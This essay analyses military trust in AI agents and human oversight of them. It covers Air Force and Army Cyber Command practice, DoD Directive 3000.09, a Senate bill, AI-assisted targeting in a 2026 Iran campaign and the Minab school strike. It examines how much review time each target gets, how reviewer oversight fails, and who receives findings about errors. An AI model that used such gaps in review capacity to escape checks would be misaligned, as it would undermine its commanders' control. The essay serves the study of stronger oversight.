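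Nobody measured trust between the wars. The records cover what people said, how they trained and how often they hit or missed. The claim that training caused the pilots' confidence is partly an inference. According to the official account of the fighter trials, confidence grew when controllers guided pilots home in bad weather, which showed them the system working, not failing. The comparison between instruments and AI is entirely Chapa's, and it leaves out a large difference. Unlike an AI agent, a cockpit dial shows one quantity, and it failed in the same few ways for decades.

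### Autumn 2026

The US Air Force now says it doesn't have enough trust in AI. In *‘It’s not science fiction’*, a Defense News report from the service's September conference, Barrett (2026) describes an expert urging it to build that trust, along with warnings about fast, reckless enemy agents under looser oversight. A week later, Tucker (2026) wrote in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions.

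The widest gap is in doctrine. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate one of its new drone wingmen, explains that pilots learn to treat any unexpected behaviour as a fault. But an agent may do something unexpected because it has found a better answer, and no Air Force guidance teaches operators to tell the difference. On the first live flight of the software that steers these aircraft, the agent had only to hold its height and speed within a set area. It made a bad turn, and Search ordered it onto a planned heading. He expects that without better guidance, operators under stress will reject whatever they don't understand.

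His remedy is a manual for supervising agents of any kind, with figures for how reliably they do particular tasks. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent, since a patrol area with one corner missing is trivial for a person but may not be for software. The figures are a good idea. Teaching people to expect surprises is riskier, because surprise is the easiest way for an operator to notice a problem, and one who learns to welcome it may fail to respond to a real failure.

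Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, argues that simulations and exercises will build operators' trust in the drones (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). The research organisation RAND wants the Air Force to treat AI skills as a matter of readiness and let airmen build them up through short certificates (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*). A certificate could test whether an airman can define a neural network or whether she can find three planted errors in fifty orders, but only the second test would help much in judging how far she relies on machine advice.

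Chapa has since become the Air Force's director of innovation, and AI systems have become harder to explain. MeriTalk reports that he now wants to build trust through leadership, culture and risk management, rather than technical transparency alone. That is realistic, but a commander can build trust in a bad system as easily as in a good one.

Army Cyber Command, which defends the army's networks and attacks others, has gone furthest in setting permissions for AI agents. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports the arrangement that its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described in October. Each agent has the same work role as a human. People watch the agents do routine tasks, every team of agents checks in daily with its human team, and a governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. For now, a person stays in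 the loop on all work.

This is much closer to how an army treats a new lieutenant than anything in the Air Force statements, and it decides permission task by task. As with Agent Network, the problem is speed. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 125 working days. If checking the work took a tenth as long as doing it, a reviewer would need twelve or thirteen days for every two days of the agent's output. Either the agent would have to wait, or the command would have to hire many reviewers, or the reviewers could check only a sample of the work. Eubank gave no error rates, so it is unclear whether a sample would be enough.

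Who defines trust will affect what gets measured. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that if lawyers and compliance officers define it, the Pentagon will pay for explanations and human approval, which are better for assigning blame than for winning wars. If operators defined trust, they would presumably ask for Search's reliability figures.

### Does distrust come first?

One prediction is that officers will distrust agents at first, and that their reliance will later grow faster than testing. Horowitz and Kahn's curve can't confirm this change over time because it compares different people at one moment. The interwar cases support each half of the prediction separately. Pilots distrusted instruments for years, which fits the first half. Bomber crews fit the second, but they seem to have had no early period of distrust in their own navigation.

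How far people rely on machine advice seems to depend on whether the advice contradicts their judgment about something they are good at, and on how soon a mistake affects them.

| Machine | Contradicts the user's own judgment? | When the user learns of an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight instruments | Often, in cloud | Within minutes | Distrust until training changed |
| Norden bombsight | Seldom | Often never, through cloud and smoke | Confidence beyond the evidence |
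| Fighter control | Sometimes | Within minutes, when no enemy appears | Confidence that grew with practice |
| Drone wingman | Often | Within seconds | Distrust, if Search is right |
| Agent that drafts and summarises | Seldom | Days later, or never | Fast reliance |

GenAI.mil fits the last row because it spread too fast to leave much time for a period of distrust. A planner at U.S. Forces Japan who regularly uses language models for campaign planning writes in War on the Rocks that they greatly cut the time needed to produce a coherent draft but can't choose between conflicting aims. Coherence is part of the danger, because a tired reviewer has no reason to pause over a draft that reads well. The war college player who still deferred to the machine after the team had found the flaw in its plan was dealing with that kind of output.

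People will probably distrust agents that act in front of skilled users, such as drone wingmen, at first, and that distrust may last longer than the agents' performance justifies. With agents that write, people will rely on them first and test them later, if at all. Forces will probably put most of their trust-building effort into the drones, because their users complain, although the drafting agents need closer monitoring.

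The West Point results count somewhat against this prediction, because they suggest that young officers may resist wrong advice better than civilians do. But the cadets were judging one aircraft at a time with the evidence in front of them. The prediction would fail if officers who had used a drafting agent for a year still found most of the errors planted in its work. It would also look weak if Army Cyber Command's board kept refusing to release a popular agent because nobody had measured its error rate.

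## Oversight: what human judgment must include

A board like Army Cyber Command's can hold back a popular agent only if someone tells the board about problems with the agent and its members are willing to listen. Armies had a similar difficulty after 1918, when they had to assess how well their own doctrine had worked.

### Two armies study their own war

In December 1919 General Hans von Seeckt, who ran the German army's disguised general staff, set up 57 committees to study the war. About 400 officers took part at first, equal to a tenth of the officers the peace treaty would let Germany keep. Seeckt told them to write briefly on four questions: which situations in the war nobody had expected beforehand, how well the old doctrine had handled them, which new methods had worked, and which problems were still unsolved. The army used their answers in the combined-arms manuals it issued from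 1921.

It was 1932 before the British army's chief, Sir George Milne, asked a committee under Lieutenant General Sir Walter Kirke to work out the lessons of the First World War and check whether the army's manuals and training reflected them. Kirke reported that year, and some of his findings were unflattering to the wartime command. Milne retired a few months later. His successor, Sir Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, kept the full report to a small circle and gave the rest of the army a milder version in 1934.

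The contrast is easy to exaggerate. The milder version still conveyed many tactical points, and the army had put its 1918 methods into its manuals long before. Seeckt's committees also analyzed how to fight a battle much better than they analyzed why Germany had lost the war.

Still, both armies relied on their own officers, and only the British softened the result. The main difference was who received the findings. Seeckt had spent most of the war on the eastern front, so criticism of the western campaigns did him little harm, and he wanted a new doctrine. Montgomery-Massingberd had been chief of staff of the British army that attacked on the Somme in 1916, so Kirke was in effect judging his work. In 1941 Bomber Command's leaders disputed Butt's figures on night bombing but couldn't suppress them, because Butt was working for Churchill's scientific adviser.

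Unwelcome findings seem to survive best when they go to someone who has the power to act on them and isn't their subject. A rule that requires people to check AI agents is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies who is told about the errors.

### What the American directive covers

The main American rule on machines and force is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

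This requirement concerns design, so a weapon can meet it if the commander is able to exercise judgment, even if she has neither the time nor the information to do so on a particular occasion. A separate clause tells people who authorise or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting.

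The directive's more detailed rules require the services to test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to test it again after changes. Trained operators must be able to see what the weapon is doing and switch it off. Three senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this when the need is urgent. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

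A headquarters would benefit from applying most of these requirements to its agents, but the directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that chooses its own targets in an area | Yes, usually with senior approval | It selects and engages without further human input |
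| Drone that attacks a tank an officer has picked | Yes, without senior approval | An operator selected the target |
| Unarmed drone that scouts the river by itself | No | It carries no weapon |
| Agent that drops the upstream crossing from the options | No, on a plain reading | It isn't a weapon system |
| Headquarters software that ranks targets for many weapons | Doubtful | It depends on what counts as part of a weapon system |

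The last row matters most for the war in Iran. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking targets already chosen. A lawyer could argue that targeting software performs those functions and so falls under the directive. Another could reply that the functions count only when they are part of a weapon, not a program running in a headquarters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should settle this by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fit.

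Strikes that use excluded software must still comply with the law of war, and American targeting doctrine requires positive identification, an estimate of harm to civilians and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. But these rules govern the people who approve strikes, and don't require anyone to measure how often the software is wrong.

The Pentagon's deadline for rewriting the directive was 3 September. That week an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump's AI mandate*, urged officials to build human control into the systems instead of only arguing about definitions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* criticises that text for lacking specific testing protocols for AI. This is fair for AI outside weapons but a little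 too broad overall, since the directive does require tests to show that AI in weapons is robust and that engineers can retrain it quickly.

### What the Senate would add

The defence policy bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June would keep the phrase about human judgment and say more about what it requires. According to Liang, the bill would require covered systems to:

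- let human operators supervise them
- give people a way to intervene or shut them down
- have fail-safes that allow manual control
- send controllers enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- comply with the law of war, treaties and rules of engagement

The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and write the directive's review process into law. It would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from helping to target one. Another section would require the Pentagon to study whether using AI erodes the skills troops need.

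The repository of near misses and the duty to keep records are the most useful additions for a headquarters. A supervisor who can stop an agent still needs a reason to do so, and records let an investigator find out why an option disappeared. When a model is updated, testers could use the repository to check whether the new version repeats an old mistake. The bill leaves open whether the service that made a mistake may decide how to describe it, which is the question the Kirke report raises.

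None of these duties was binding by autumn. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong limits in the final text. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, refers to the measure as S. 4784. Congress usually finishes its defence policy bill in December, and at the start of that month there was no sign that this one had become law.

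### British and NATO wording

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, sets the American standard beside those of its allies.

| Source | Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Britain, 2024 | "appropriate human oversight" | AI across defence |
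| NATO, 2021, revised 2024 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | AI across defence |
| Forty-two states, 2025 | "meaningful human control" | Lethal autonomous weapons |

The Cove treats the American, British and NATO versions as closely related, and their wording is similar. NATO's phrase nearly repeats one of the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI. The versions differ more in scope. The British and NATO standards cover planning agents, although "appropriate" is no clearer in those texts. The American ethical principles also cover planning agents, but the detailed American duties on testing and training apply only to weapons.

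The Cove's article describes a commander who gets a target recommendation from an ally's AI at 2.47 am, with a reported confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, thirty of them for the legal officer. Nobody in the room built the model, and Australia has no published standard for the situation. The commander has to ask over the radio whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own.

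The article proposes a script of five questions for the legal officer, starting with whether the target is lawful based on evidence the unit holds independently of the AI. That is the right question, but asking all five in thirty seconds leaves six seconds for each. A staff could use the script properly only if it prepared most of the answers beforehand or the commander was willing to let the target go.

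### Thirteen thousand targets

American forces began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to pick out top-priority targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the campaign's first 24 hours.

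Steckler reports that a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official said older image-recognition software raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The 5,000 figure is a measure of capacity, and strikes averaged about 340 a day over the campaign.

The time available to review each target depends on which daily target count one uses. At 5,000 targets a day, a single reviewer working around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each.

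| Pace | Targets a day | One reviewer at a time | Twenty reviewers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 84 minutes |
| First day | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Reported capacity | 5,000 | 17 seconds | 5 minutes 46 seconds |
| Stated goal of 1,000 decisions an hour | 24,000 | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

Keeping twenty reviewers on duty around the clock takes sixty people working eight-hour shifts. If one person needs half an hour to review each target, 5,000 targets a day would require about 104 reviewers on duty at once, or more than 300 people across three shifts.

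These figures are not a record of what happened, because Central Command has not published how many people reviewed targets or how long they took. Staff had also studied many fixed targets for years before the war. A well-staffed team could have reviewed targets carefully at the campaign's average pace, but not at 5,000 a day unless it reviewed only a sample or grew several times larger.

In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that an AI system Israel used in Gaza, called Lavender, had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, that officers put its error rate at about 10 per cent, and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Cove sensibly argues that, whichever account is right, a force that uses AI recommendations on that scale needs a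 written procedure that outsiders can check.

Nobody outside the programme knows how accurate Maven was over Iran. Kane and Chaudhry cite tests by an American army corps in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. The software has changed a great deal since and may now be far more accurate. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but the complaint about missing accuracy data doesn't depend on the institute's views. The Pentagon could answer it by publishing newer test results.

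The campaign against Iran has not achieved what its planners wanted. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reported in late November that Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI had largely worked, but that the people using it may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks leaders mistook speed and scale for victory.

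### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, an American missile attack hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children, though counts differ between reports.

The cause of the bad coordinates is fairly well established. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the naval base next door. Officers at Central Command drew up the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, adds that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the analyst's note, and the databases that might have passed on the warning didn't share information.

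AI's role is much less clear. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on former military leaders who know how American forces choose targets. They say the base would have been on a list compiled over decades, that lawyers scrutinise such lists, and that people would normally have rechecked the target a day or two before the attack. They also say AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Kane and Chaudhry likewise found in August that the evidence pointed to old intelligence and unconnected databases, not to a distinct AI error.

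In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the review's list of contributing causes as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline mentions only AI, which comes last in that list.

These accounts are compatible, because relying on AI could have done harm even if AI didn't choose the school. Staff may have assumed that software had already compared the list with recent images, or software may have replaced people who would have looked. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reported in July that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian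 Law* (2026), written by lawyers for the blog Opinio Juris, similarly argues that AI probably didn't create the faulty intelligence but can amplify weaknesses already in the system. But nobody has yet shown publicly that Maven or Claude recommended the school, or that any particular person skipped a check because of them.

Better-written rules on autonomous weapons would not have helped, because the missiles went where officers had sent them. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, but the commanders meant to hit that building and were wrong about what it was. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the law of war requires forces to take every feasible precaution.

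If Semafor's sources are right about the usual procedure, people reviewed and approved the target. Human judgment therefore has to include more than a person's presence. A reviewer needs recent evidence from outside the list under review, such as a new photograph, and enough time to look at it. She needs to be able to remove a target without damaging her career. Someone also has to check the reviewers, by planting known errors or rechecking a sample of approved targets. Similarly, the engineer at the bridge can't usefully review an agent's plan if all he has is the river report that the agent used.

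### Who received the findings

The Pentagon did seek an independent view of Minab. According to an official's account in Egypt Independent, an early review led to a thorough inquiry by people outside Central Command and the agencies involved in the strike. That is better than the British army managed in 1932. But in April the investigators gave their findings to Central Command, whose officers had drawn up the coordinates. The official attributed the delay that followed to failures that went back years and needed more study.

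In July The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted that there was still no final public account of the strike after more than 120 days, although the military had relevant evidence almost at once. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The delay may have an innocent explanation, since the inquiry covers several agencies and a war was still going on. But it has had one of the same effects as Montgomery-Massingberd's editing, because most officers who will review AI recommendations next year can't read the full account of the worst known failure in the system they will be using.

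### The test office and the case for speed

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is supposed to report unwelcome findings about weapons before a war. Congress created the post in 1983, partly because it didn't trust the services to test their own weapons. The directive makes the director's office responsible for setting realistic test standards for autonomous weapons, judging whether the weapons meet those standards, and setting rules for collecting data after fielding.

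Hegseth cut the office in May 2025. Kane and Chaudhry say it lost about half its staff, while Steckler says it lost nearly 74 per cent of its staff and 80 per cent of its budget. The staff figures may differ because one includes contractors. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Senate bill would give it more work, despite the proposed two-thirds cut in its budget.

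Other checks are also weak. Congressional auditors reported that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (described in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance committee in the previous year's defence bill, but by August the Pentagon had missed the deadline for all three.

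There is a serious case for fielding AI quickly anyway. Ukraine has cut its approval time for drones from a year or two to as little as two weeks. When a new drone fails, a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "we simply stop using it." Delay also kills people when troops go without something that would have worked. Some of the Pentagon's checks also have little to do with whether AI gives good answers. Security approval for a network can take twelve to eighteen months, by which time the supplier has replaced the model. Kane and Chaudhry want to speed up security approval and keep a separate test of whether the system does what its supplier claims.

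Minab partly supports the case for adopting AI quickly. People working with old, unconnected databases missed a warning for years, and software that compared every listed target with recent images might have flagged a school. The Decoder notes that AI is supposed to close those gaps. If a force delayed such a tool for two years of testing, the delay could lead to deaths that the tool would have prevented.

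A Ukrainian soldier sees a bad drone miss, but a headquarters may never learn that an agent left out the best crossing. Quick fielding therefore suits tools whose failures do little harm and are easy to see. A force could also field other tools early if it kept the old process running alongside them for a while, so that staff could compare the two. That needs more people at first, which is hard to manage during staff cuts.

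Steckler gives examples of problems caused by rushing new technology into service. The American military fielded Switchblade drones with limited testing, and they performed badly against the level of jamming in Ukraine. In Vietnam, marines received a new rifle that often failed. Rushing also creates distrust. In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis in the Red Sea delayed an AI software update because the captain wasn't sure how it would behave in combat. Published test results might have got that update installed sooner.

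### Before or after the first failures

The United States wrote its main rule for autonomous weapons in 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. This was after the Patriot accidents of 2003 but before the Pentagon had fielded the kinds of weapon that worried people most. Rules for software that advises commanders are arriving after the first disasters. Most of the Senate's duties, the idea of an incident repository and the September hearing all came after Minab. Witnesses at that hearing warned that a person's approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions AI has shaped, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

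The interwar record suggests that armed forces normally address their weaknesses late. The RAF checked its bombing accuracy only after two years of war, and the Army Air Corps improved its instrument training only after airmen had died. The best exception is the radar research station at Bawdsey, where scientists measured the network's errors before any bomber came. They did so because they worked beside the people who would use the network and because the head of Fighter Command wanted the answers.

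A failure also tends to produce a rule against its most visible cause. After Minab, the visible causes are old data and unconnected databases, so the most likely reform is to link the databases and have AI check them. That would probably prevent another Minab. It would also let a staff process more targets, without guaranteeing more time or people to review them. If this prediction is right, the Pentagon's new rules will contain a lot about data and little about how long a reviewer should have, how many errors reviewers catch, or who must be told.

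The prediction would be wrong if the rewritten directive covered planning and targeting software and set a minimum standard for review. It would also be wrong if the Pentagon published the Minab findings in full and rebuilt the test office. It would look doubtful if the services began measuring their reviewers' error rates before an accident involving an agent forced them to.
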